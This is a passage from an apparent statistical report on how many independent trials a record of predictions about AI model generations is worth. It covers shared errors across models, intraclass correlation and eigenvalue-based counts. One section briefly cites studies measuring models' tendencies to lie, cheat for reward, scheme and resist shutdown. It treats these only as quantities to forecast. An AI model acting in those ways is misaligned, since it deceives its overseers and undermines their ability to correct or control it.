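*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares outputs by compressing them. Compression saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two replies with patterns in common take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The distance between them is the compressed size of the pair minus that of the smaller reply, divided by that of the larger. If each reply compresses to 400 bytes, the distance is 0.5 when the pair compresses to 600 bytes and 0.95 when it compresses to 780.

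Replies can also compress well together merely because they have similar lengths or letter frequencies. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every reply 20 times, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions did not explain.

Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs whose replies differed more shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The correlation averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122 that reflects variation across the ten sets. To calculate the interval for each set, they resampled models instead of pairs, because each model appears in 37 of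 the 703 pairs.

A correlation of that size explains only about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. Still, when answering by majority vote, groups of five models that the researchers chose for their diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method is a limited test of lineage because the distance may reflect weights, post-training, the instructions that accompany a prompt or the settings for generating text. Tieman and Markou don't present it as evidence of descent. Its best use for a prediction record is to flag pairs of models whose origins deserve a closer look.

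### Shared mistakes across developers

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models' errors. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, and they had models rate a set of résumés for particular jobs. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so for the leaderboards the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. For the résumés, they subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated one model's differences with another's.

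| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 | not applicable |
| Average agreement when both err | 0.423 | 0.60 | not applicable |
| Correlation of differences, separate companies | not applicable | not applicable | 0.65 |
| Effect of same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
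| Effect of same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The bottom row adds up the regression's accuracy terms for two models that are each one standard deviation above average. The effect of a shared company on the résumé ratings is small enough that it could be due to chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on the Helm leaderboard, agreed more than they would have by guessing at random.

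A shared company and architecture together add 0.142 to the measure of shared errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard, nearly three times the effect of higher accuracy. On Helm, higher accuracy has about six times the effect of a shared company. So accurate models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and an analyst can't assume that their results are independent.

The chance levels in the table are too low because they assume that a model in error picks among the wrong answers at random. Test writers include wrong answers that look right, and these attract models of every origin. Accurate models also fail mostly on the hardest questions and on those where the answer key is wrong. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the true answer and be counted as sharing a mistake. Tieman and Markou deal with tempting answers by using all the other models to estimate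 how strongly each question draws models to the same error.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. That 99.87% match is hard to explain by tempting answers alone, and it is higher than the 97% match on shared errors between two Llama models with a documented family connection. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that directly linked text-unicorn and Palmyra. The match doesn't establish how the two are connected, but an analyst should put them in one cluster until someone shows that they are separate.

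Forecasting errors provide another comparison, one closer to the subject of prediction records. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the average correlation was about the same after Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. Spiro concludes that the three models act as one source with some noise.

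The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Two forecasters who know nothing and pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half the answers are yes, would have errors that correlate at 0.75. Each forecast has a variance of 1/12, the outcome has a variance of 1/4, and the errors have only the outcome in common, so the correlation is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12). Spiro found about the same correlation for two of the three pairs of models. Any quirk in the human ratings raises the résumé correlations in the same way. Spiro mentions that errors among human forecasters usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison would be fair only if those figures came from the same formula and kind of question.

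The average errors are more convincing evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't try to separate them.

### Common descent or convergence

Models may resemble each other because they share an ancestor or because they have converged on the same task. Birds and bats, for example, evolved wings separately. Likewise, two developers who work separately will both produce models that can name the capital of France.

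One way to separate the two explanations is to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families on the same questions. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation was 0.14 higher within families than between them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activity of 15 open models to read their verdicts on true and false statements. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. Family membership adds 0.10 to 0.14 to the correlation, but most of the correlation is also present between families.

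We can't attribute all the rest to convergence, because family names reflect only the descent that developers have disclosed, and two companies' models may share data or have learned from a third company's outputs. The link between accuracy and shared errors in Kim and colleagues' regression is similarly ambiguous, since the developers of the best models may also use the most similar data.

The reason two models share errors affects how an analyst should count predictions about them. Suppose that Alder 2 and Birch 2, from the example record, give many of the same wrong answers. If Birch trained its model on Alder 2's outputs, a flaw in Alder 2 would have passed to Birch 2 and could have reversed the outcomes of predictions about both. The 12 predictions about them then belong in one cluster, even though different companies developed the models. A prediction about a third company with no such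 link would still add a mostly separate trial.

If both models instead learned algebra from ordinary textbooks and get the same badly worded questions wrong, a problem at Alder would not have affected Birch 2, so the two generations can stay in separate clusters. But a forecaster who could see that any competent model would pass an algebra test deserves little credit for predicting it twice.

Models can also converge for a reason that nobody could have counted on. If every developer adopted the same new training method in one year, and the method might well have failed, it was a common shock to the whole field. The analyst should then group the affected predictions by period.

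### From shared answers to shared outcomes

None of these correlations can directly replace ρ in the formula for effective sample size, because they compare finished models across many questions, while ρ describes how prediction results would vary together if the training runs had turned out differently.

Two models can give similar answers while predictions about them turn out differently, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose two fine-tunes of one base model take a test of 1,000 questions. The first gets 710 right. The second misses the same 290 and 20 more, so it gets 690 right. The correlation between their answers is 0.95, but a forecaster who predicted that each would score over 70% would be right about the first and wrong about the second.

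Suppose two models from unrelated developers both score 85%, and their errors are uncorrelated. But if both would have scored 60% without a training method that their developers copied from the same paper, the predictions that each model would pass 70% both depended on that method, so ρ for those two predictions is close to 1.

Many predictions are about scores, so it would help to know whether a model's descent carries information about its scores. Tamura and colleagues tested this with the 2,934 Hugging Face models and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks. They used the results of other models to predict which questions a model would get right. Their simplest method averaged the results of the model's close relatives on the same question.

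A more elaborate approach uses known results to learn a list of numbers for each model and each question. Combining a model's list with a question's list gives the probability of a correct answer. Tamura and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the squared difference between a parent model's list and its child's. The penalty keeps the lists of related models similar unless the data support a difference. The method can then use the parents' lists to help estimate the list of a new model with few results.

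Using known family links raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored them. With as few as ten answered questions from a new model, the predictions came close to those of methods that had full results. Yax and colleagues predicted scores on six benchmarks without any disclosed family links, using their output-based similarities instead. Each time, they left a whole family out when fitting the method, and the similarities still predicted that family's performance.

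These results support treating fine-tunes of the same base as related trials, since one model's score helps predict the other's. They are weaker evidence about successive flagship models from one company, because Tamura and colleagues linked models by fine-tuning and merging, which pass on weights directly. A developer that pre-trains a new base may carry over only its data, methods and staff.

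## Estimating how far outcomes within a generation move together

An analyst can trace lineage to identify which predictions belong in one cluster, but not to measure how strongly their outcomes move together (ρ). The record itself is the first place to look for an estimate of ρ.

### Working out ρ from hits and misses

The usual estimator comes from the analysis of variance, a method that compares the differences between groups with the differences inside them. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give the formulas for medical measurements, where the groups are patients. For a prediction record with G generations and m predictions on each, they become:

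between-generation mean square = m × (sum of squared gaps between each generation's success rate and the overall rate) / (G − 1)

within-generation mean square = (sum of squared gaps between each result and its own generation's success rate) / (Gm − G)

The overall success rate in the example record is 11/12. Three generations lie 1/12 above it, and Birch 2, with a rate of 2/3, lies 1/4 below it. The squared gaps add up to 1/12. Multiplying this sum by 6 and dividing by 3 gives a between-generation mean square of 0.167.

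In each of the first three generations, every result equals the generation's rate, so these generations add nothing to the second sum. Birch 2 has four hits, each 1/3 above its rate, and two misses, each 2/3 below it. The squares of these differences add up to 4/3, and dividing by 20 gives a within-generation mean square of 0.067.

If generations didn't really differ, their success rates would still vary a little by chance, and the two mean squares would be equal on average. The excess of the first over the second, divided by m, therefore estimates the variance between generations. Here it is 0.1/6, or 0.0167. The variance within generations is 0.0667, so the share of variance between generations is 0.0167/0.0833, or 0.2. In one line:

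ρ = (between − within) / [between + (m − 1) × within] = (0.167 − 0.067) / (0.167 + 5 × 0.067) = 0.2

Mondal and colleagues note that this estimator tends to come out too low. Its uncertainty is a bigger problem. The method they describe for a 95% interval divides the ratio of the two mean squares, 2.5 here, by the upper and lower limits of the F distribution, which shows how such ratios vary by chance. For four generations of six predictions each, the limits are 3.86 and 0.071, and the results are 0.65 and 35.4. Converting each result x to a correlation with (x − 1)/(x + 5) gives −0.06 and 0.85. A share of variance can't be negative, so the interval runs from about 0 to 0.85.

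A more common method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which would give about −0.2 to 0.6 and make the high values look less plausible than they are. Mondal and colleagues criticise this method because estimates of ρ scatter unevenly around the true value when it is near 0 or 1.

### Why four generations cannot settle ρ

Even the range from 0 to 0.85 is rough, because the method is exact only if the results in every generation follow a bell curve with the same spread. Hits and misses don't follow a bell curve, and three generations in the example record have no spread at all. Shan (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Intervals for the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Clustered Binary Data*, warns that large-sample intervals for yes/no data often perform badly when the sample is small or the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. A record of 24 predictions with a 92% success rate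 has both problems.

The problem is that four generations provide little information, not that the estimator is a poor choice. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a study of health in Tanzania, uses the same estimator because earlier work had found that it performs well with yes/no outcomes.

With 22 of 24 predictions correct, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on whether the two misses fall in the same generation. It is 0.2 if they do and −0.06 if they don't. If the misses fell at random, they would share a generation with probability 5/23, or 22%, so the pattern in the example record would not be unusual even if ρ were 0.

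High values of ρ are just as hard to rule out. In the earlier example, a 1 in 20 risk of a botched training run puts ρ at about 0.5. But 81% of records with four generations would contain no botched run (0.95⁴), and the hits and misses in those records would show almost no sign of that risk. A record with no misses gives no estimate of ρ at all, because both mean squares are zero.

Suppose the forecaster now makes six predictions about a fifth generation. The estimate stays at 0.2 if all six are right, but rises to 0.77 if all six are wrong.

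Medical researchers have the same difficulty even with far more clusters. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* calls estimates of ρ "often very imprecise", especially with few clusters. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* repeats advice from the statisticians Donner and Klar not to overrate the stability of an estimate from fewer than about 40 clusters. If the example record had 40 generations and the same two mean squares, the interval for ρ would still run from roughly 0.1 to 0.35.

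### Forecast errors are not scores

An analyst can't estimate ρ from the record and has to look elsewhere. The most plentiful data are models' scores on tests, but these are easy to misuse, because the analyst needs to know whether the forecaster's errors move together, not just whether the scores do. Scores on most tests correlate strongly because they have risen together for years, and a forecaster who expected that rise has already taken it into account.

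Suppose a forecaster predicts the scores of four successive generations on a law test and a chemistry test:

| Generation | Law: predicted | Law: actual | Law: error | Chemistry: predicted | Chemistry: actual | Chemistry: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 52 | +2 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Second | 60 | 58 | −2 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Third | 70 | 72 | +2 | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Fourth | 80 | 78 | −2 | 70 | 68 | −2 |

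The correlation between the actual scores is 0.96. The correlation between the errors is exactly 0, because knowing that the forecaster was too low on law doesn't help predict the error on chemistry. If each prediction was that the score would reach at least the predicted value, the hit-or-miss outcomes also have a correlation of 0. Using 0.96 as ρ would reduce the eight predictions to little more than four independent ones, even though the errors give no reason to reduce the count.

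But suppose a second forecaster expected no progress and predicted 50 on law and 40 on chemistry every time. This forecaster's errors would include the entire rise in scores and would have a correlation of 0.96, even though the models are the same. So ρ depends on what the forecaster failed to foresee as well as on the models, and two people who predict the same tests can need different values.

Errors and hits also have different correlations. An analyst who reports the average size of the errors needs the correlation between errors. A success rate needs the correlation between hits and misses, which is usually smaller, because a hit that barely succeeds counts the same as one that succeeds easily. If the errors follow a bell curve and every prediction has the same chance of success, the conversion is:

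| Correlation between errors | ρ for hits and misses, 50% success | ρ for hits and misses, 92% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The same pattern appears in medicine. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that ρ for yes/no outcomes depends on how common the outcome is. In British data on diabetes, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found much larger correlations on the scale of an underlying continuous quantity than on that of plain proportions. The design effect for a success rate needs the correlation for plain proportions, so an analyst who borrows a correlation has to check its scale.

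### What test scores can tell us

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary and 15 in its account of the method. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are noisy.

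For a forecaster, the most useful result is the small gap between 0.79 and 0.68. It suggests that spreading predictions across mathematics, programming and general reasoning may make them less independent than the subjects' names imply. The 0.73 is much weaker evidence about ρ, because it partly reflects progress that anyone could have predicted. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period correlate more strongly. One of these benchmarks, METR's time-horizon measure, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

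Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed part of the predictable progress from 19 models' scores on five tests by fitting a straight line to each test's scores by release date. The models' distances above or below these lines still had an average correlation of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 for the raw scores, but that figure is the average for a wider set of eight tests. The raw average for the same five tests must have been about 0.87, judging by how much of the variation a single component explained, so removing the trend lowered the correlation more than the paper implies.

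Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size instead. Using public leaderboard results on 19 sets of language and reasoning problems, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each score from the number of weights in the model. With the effect of size removed, the average rank correlation between the sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

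These remainders are the closest published substitute for forecast errors. They are the errors a forecaster would make knowing only a model's release date, or only its size. A real forecaster may also know about new data and training methods, which should make the errors less correlated. But Krakauer and Kearns fitted their curves after seeing all the scores, while a real forecaster has to extend the curve into the future. If progress suddenly speeds up, every prediction will be too low at once. With a success rate of 92%, error correlations of 0.48 and 0.71 would convert to ρ values of about 0.2 and 0.4.

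### One general ability or many

Correlations this high suggest that a few underlying factors drive many scores. Researchers look for these factors with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as using a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many models were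 missing scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated these from the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

The second component is a reason to allow for a developer effect, because a forecaster who underestimates how much Anthropic cares about programming agents could make the same mistake about several Claude generations in a row.

The first component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and they have different consequences for ρ. If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability governs all the scores, so a disappointing training run would lower them together and ρ would be high. If the contingent explanation is right, the developer has to work on each skill separately, and all the scores rise because the developer funds all the work. A failure in the chemistry data would then not affect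 the law score, and ρ could be low. Benchmark scores look much the same under both explanations, but Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one.

The general factor may also be weakening. When Krakauer divided the models by period, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 on. The average correlation in the last group was 0.43. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish a decline, but a decline would make sense if developers had begun to train some models specifically for step-by-step reasoning.

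Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the shared part of five scores pushes the average towards −0.25 in any data, because above-average results on one test must then be balanced by below-average results on others. The negative average therefore isn't good evidence that models trade one skill against another. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. These were competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). Predictions about the two tests in one of these pairs should probably have a higher ρ than predictions about tests from different pairs.

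### Honesty, refusal and other dispositions

Many predictions concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it will lie, refuse a dangerous request or cheat to earn a higher reward. There is little evidence on how forecast errors about these tendencies move together. Several recent studies examine the tendencies themselves, but their results conflict.

The strongest case for a common factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which put 24 models from nine companies through 904 scenarios designed to test 37 behaviours, such as admitting mistakes or accepting shutdown. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the replies. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and the first component explained 60.2% of the variation, against 7.8% for the second. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't rise and fall with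 the rest.

There are several reasons not to read 0.54 as ρ. Models' positions on the common factor had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so about half of what the factor measures may be general progress that a forecaster could have expected. One judge scored everything, and any habit of that judge would make the behaviours look more alike. Positions also differed by company, with the top five models all coming from Anthropic and OpenAI and the bottom three all from Mistral. Petrova and Burden point out that the pattern could arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once.

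The pattern nearly disappears within one company. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests of honesty, reward hacking, scheming and similar behaviour. The average rank correlation was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but only a fifth of Petrova and Burden's figure. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance. The two studies used different tests, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to comparing models from a single company. Still, a forecaster who predicts successive models from OpenAI should give more weight to the lower figure.

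The same OpenAI researchers ran an experiment that bears on ρ more directly than any correlation between finished models. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. When the replacement conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that gave it impossible programming tasks to see whether it would cheat. Its score for not cheating on those tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

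Test results can be correlated because some companies are better than others. Here the company and most of the training were the same, and one change moved dozens of outcomes, so this is a small example of a common shock. A last-minute decision by OpenAI to include or leave out such data could reverse several of a forecaster's results together, although a shift of 9 points reverses only close predictions.

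The low correlation of 0.107 is consistent with the experiment. Successive releases differ in many ways, and these other changes can hide the common shock even though it is real. For example, one change may improve honesty while another makes cheating more common.

Narrower studies help show which dispositions vary together. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that refusals of very different harmful requests behaved almost as a single trait, with a first factor 7.37 times as large as the second. Predictions that a model will refuse each of six kinds of harmful request may therefore provide little more independent evidence than one prediction.

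*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) was broader, covering eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. One factor reflected how strictly models refuse requests, and another reflected their results on two tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. The correlation between these two factors was only 0.01. Predictions about refusal and truthfulness may therefore be nearly independent, at least when they depend on differences like those among these models.

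One of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, penalises models for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. It sat at the opposite end of the strictness factor from the tests that reward refusal. If a developer makes a model stricter than expected, a prediction that it will refuse dangerous requests is more likely to succeed and a prediction that it won't refuse harmless ones is more likely to fail, so the two results are negatively correlated. Including both predictions in a record makes its success rate steadier, because a surprise about strictness helps one and hurts the other.

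Dispositions also change in different ways as models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected earlier findings in which larger models flattered users more but judged their own certainty better. It also measured how much training it took to correct several faults in open models of different sizes. The fitted trends imply that a model ten times as large needs about three times as much computing power to correct risky attitudes that it states, but about a tenth less to correct false answers. The result for flattery was too uncertain to classify. A forecaster who expects every disposition to improve with size, or every one to get worse, will therefore be right about some and wrong about others. But a forecaster who knows these trends can allow for them, so they don't show how the remaining errors correlate.

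### Borrowing a range when data are thin

Researchers who plan medical trials often have no good estimate of ρ, so they borrow estimates from earlier trials. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* mentions a collection of 1,039 estimates from 31 studies, with an overall value of 0.01 and half of the estimates between 0 and 0.03. Those numbers are no use for AI, because patients who share a doctor have far less in common than six scores from one set of weights, but the way researchers combine such estimates is more useful.

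*Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* (Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team planned a trial for stroke patients. Their preliminary trial, with 413 patients in 12 clusters, gave an estimate of 0.00 for the correlation within clusters, which they considered too imprecise to use alone. They gathered 34 estimates from 16 trials, and eight team members rated how relevant each trial and outcome was to the new one. A statistical model then combined the estimates, giving more weight to the relevant and precise ones, and produced a range of plausible values. One borrowed estimate wouldn't have been enough, because the 34 ranged from 0.00 to 0.40, and the largest came from a trial with just four clusters.

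No comparable collection exists for predictions about AI, so the range for ρ has to come from weaker evidence and a good deal of judgment. For predictions about test scores, the remainders in Krakauer's and Kearns's data suggest a ρ of about 0.2 to 0.4 when most predictions succeed. A reasonable middle value is 0.3. A low value of 0.1 allows for a forecaster who understands more than the general trend and errs mostly on individual tests. A high value of 0.6 allows for failures that affect a whole generation. Studies of released models probably understate such failures, since a developer may never release a model whose training run went very badly.

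The example record's estimate of 0.2 falls inside this range, but its interval is so wide that it gives little reason to prefer this range to any other. The values to carry forward are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The range for dispositions should start at 0, given how little OpenAI's models varied together. The value chosen should also depend on the mix of predictions. It should be near the top of the range or above it for six predictions about refusing harmful requests, and lower for a mix of refusal, truthfulness and flattery.

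The forecaster should write down the range and the reasons for it before the results come in. Otherwise someone who wants the record to look large can choose 0.1 after a good year, a critic can choose 0.6, and both can cite a study. If later results point to a value outside the range, the analyst can report it too, but should keep the original three values in the record.

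## Computing the effective sample size

The quickest way to turn a range for ρ into a number of trials is to put each value into the basic formula, which for the example record is 24 / (1 + 5ρ). At ρ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the record is worth 16, 9.6 and 6 independent trials. A ρ of 0.5 gives 6.9. The record's own estimate of 0.2 gives 12, and the top of the interval around that estimate, 0.85, gives 4.6.

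This calculation requires only one guess, and it suits a record whose clusters are about the same size and mostly independent of each other. Many records don't meet both conditions. A forecaster may make most of their predictions about one famous model, and two generations from the same developer usually have something in common.

### When one generation has most of the predictions

Suppose the forecaster had written 15 predictions about Alder 1 and three about each of the other generations. The number correct in a generation with mᵢ predictions has variance mᵢσ²[1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ], as before. Adding these variances up and dividing by n², where n is the total number of predictions, leads to:

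effective sample size = n / [1 + (m* − 1)ρ], where m* = Σmᵢ² / n

m* is the average cluster size, weighted by the number of predictions in each cluster. Here 15 predictions are in one cluster and nine are in clusters of three, so m* is (15 × 15 + 9 × 3)/24, or 10.5. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 4.2. Using the ordinary average of six predictions per generation instead would give 6.9.

The extra predictions about Alder 1 make the success rate less precise. With three predictions on each of the four generations, the record would have been worth 6 independent trials. Twelve more about Alder 1 reduce that to 4.2, because the overall rate now depends mostly on how one training run turned out.

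Averaging the generations' success rates with equal weights, instead of pooling the predictions, brings the effective sample size back up to 6.3. The most precise weights are proportional to mᵢ / [1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ], the effective sample size of generation i alone, and give 6.4 overall. Equal weights are nearly as precise and don't require a value for ρ.

### A correlation for every pair

When clusters are related to each other, the analyst can write down a table, R, with a row and a column for every prediction. Each entry is the correlation between two predictions' outcomes, and the entries on the diagonal are 1. The variance of the success rate is σ²/n² times the sum of the whole table, so:

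effective sample size = n² / (sum of all entries in R)

The example record contains two lineages, Alder and Birch, with two generations each and six predictions about each generation. Suppose two predictions have a correlation of 0.5 if they concern the same generation, 0.3 if they concern different generations from the same developer, and 0.1 if they concern different developers. Each row of the correlation matrix then contains one 1, five entries of 0.5, six of 0.3 and twelve of 0.1, which add up to 6.5. The 24 rows add up to 156, so the effective sample size is 24²/156, or about 3.7.

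The effective sample size is smaller than the number of generations, a result the basic formula can never give because it assumes that generations are unrelated. Much of the reduction comes from weak correlations. Each prediction has twelve correlations of 0.1, which together add 1.2 to the row, more than the prediction's own variance of 1.

Only the average correlation matters for a success rate, so there is no need to judge all 276 pairs one at a time. In this table, the average correlation between different predictions is 5.5/23, or 0.24. Treating the record as one cluster of 24 with that correlation gives 24/(1 + 23 × 0.24), which is 3.7 again. So a critic who thinks that everything in AI is loosely connected, with an average correlation of about a quarter, is in effect claiming that the record holds fewer than four independent trials.

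Filling in the table is worth the effort when its rows differ, for example because some predictions share a leaked test or compare two models. The table can also include negative correlations. For example, a prediction that a model will refuse dangerous requests and a prediction that it won't refuse harmless ones might have a correlation of −0.3. The four entries then add up to 1.4, so the pair counts as 4/1.4, or about 2.9 trials, compared with 2 for unrelated predictions.

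Guessing the correlations can produce a table that no set of events could match. If three predictions all had correlations of −0.6 with each other, the table's nine entries, including the 1s on the diagonal, would add up to −0.6, and the average of the predictions would have a negative variance, which is impossible. Building the table from named causes, each with its share of the variance, avoids this problem.

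### How biologists fill in the table

Biologists use a family tree to work out how strongly species are correlated. In the usual model, a trait drifts at random as a lineage ages, and two species share the drift that occurred before their lineages split. Their correlation is the fraction of their history they share. We can read the numbers in the example the same way. Of the total variance, 0.1 arises on the trunk that all AI models share, 0.2 on each developer's branch, and 0.2 on each generation's twig. The remaining 0.5 comes from the individual question.

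In Felsenstein's extreme case, 200 species count as two because nothing changes after the split. Arcadia Science gives a less extreme example, COX1, a gene that biologists use to identify species. It has changed so much among animals that the number of effectively different sequences may be close to the number of species. In most plants and fungi, it has changed so slowly that even distant relatives can have nearly identical versions. Two trees with the same number of branches can therefore hold very different amounts of evidence. AI models can vary in the same way, so release dates alone don't show whether two Alder generations a year apart are almost the same network or the later one is a complete rebuild.

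Felsenstein's solution, called independent contrasts, subtracts one sister species' value from the other's to remove the history they share. This helps biologists test whether two traits change together, and it could help test whether a forecaster does better on models with a new training method. It can't correct a success rate, because the subtraction removes the overall level along with the shared history. According to Arcadia Science, some reviewers in 1985 wanted a simple method that worked without a family tree, but Felsenstein didn't offer one.

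### Generations that resemble their predecessors

If all four generations came from one developer, each building on the last, neighbours would resemble each other more than distant generations do. Let r be the correlation between the underlying success rates of two successive generations, and suppose it fades to r² two steps apart, r³ three steps apart and so on. Applying the table method to the G generations gives:

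effective number of generations = G² / [G + 2(G − 1)r + 2(G − 2)r² + … + 2rᴳ⁻¹]

With G = 4 and r = 0.5, the denominator is 4 + 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 8.25, so the four generations count as about 1.9 independent ones. For a long series, the formula approaches G(1 − r)/(1 + r). This approximation gives 1.3 here, which is too low, so a short record needs the full formula.

The result replaces G in the second term of the variance formula, σ²(1 − ρ)/(Gm) + σ²ρ/G. The first term still uses the actual number of generations, because luck on individual questions doesn't carry over from one generation to the next. At ρ = 0.5, the 24 predictions are then equivalent to 3.6 independent trials, about half of the 6.9 for unrelated generations.

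Using the same r for every step simplifies the calculation, but the correlation between successive generations can vary. A developer that trains a new base from scratch probably weakens the correlation with the previous generation, while one that gives an old base another round of post-training barely weakens it. The analyst can use a different r for each step and multiply the values to get the correlation between any two generations. If the steps are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the first and last generations have a correlation of only 0.13.

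### Counting eigenvalues

Other researchers count trials from the eigenvalues of R. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one principal component, or pattern of variation, accounts for, and the eigenvalues always add up to n. Every eigenvalue is 1 if all the predictions are independent, while one eigenvalue is n and the rest are 0 if the predictions all succeed or fail together.

Two common formulas use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the n predictions. One divides n by the largest eigenvalue. The other divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. Both give n for independent predictions and 1 for identical ones, but their results can differ widely when predictions are partly correlated.

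The table that made the example record worth 3.7 trials has these eigenvalues:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | How many |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 predictions do well or badly together | 6.5 | 1 |
| Alder does well when Birch does badly | 4.1 | 1 |
| One generation does better than the same developer's other generation | 1.7 | 2 |
| Individual questions differ within a generation | 0.5 | 20 |

Dividing 24 by the largest eigenvalue gives 3.7 again. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to 69.8, so the other formula gives 576/69.8, or 8.2. This larger number measures how many distinct ways the outcomes can vary, which is useful for other purposes. But when Alder does well and Birch does badly, the two cancel out in the success rate. The rate is thrown off only when all the outcomes move together, so 3.7 is the right count for a success rate.

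Dividing by the largest eigenvalue can also mislead, though it errs by giving too low a count. If five of ten predictions always come out alike and the other five are independent of everything else, the largest eigenvalue is 5, which gives a count of 2. But the plain success rate carries as much information as 3.3 independent trials, and an average that counts the five identical predictions as one carries as much as 6.

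Eigenvalue counts suit data in which the same items have many outcomes, because the correlations can then be measured, but a prediction has only one outcome. Even if the forecaster had covered the same six subjects on all four generations, four observations per subject could produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, so neither formula could count more than three trials, however many were actually independent. The example record is even less suitable, because a prediction that succeeds every time has no measurable correlation with anything. If the correlations are guessed instead, computing eigenvalues from them adds no information to the guesses.

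### Weights set by judgement

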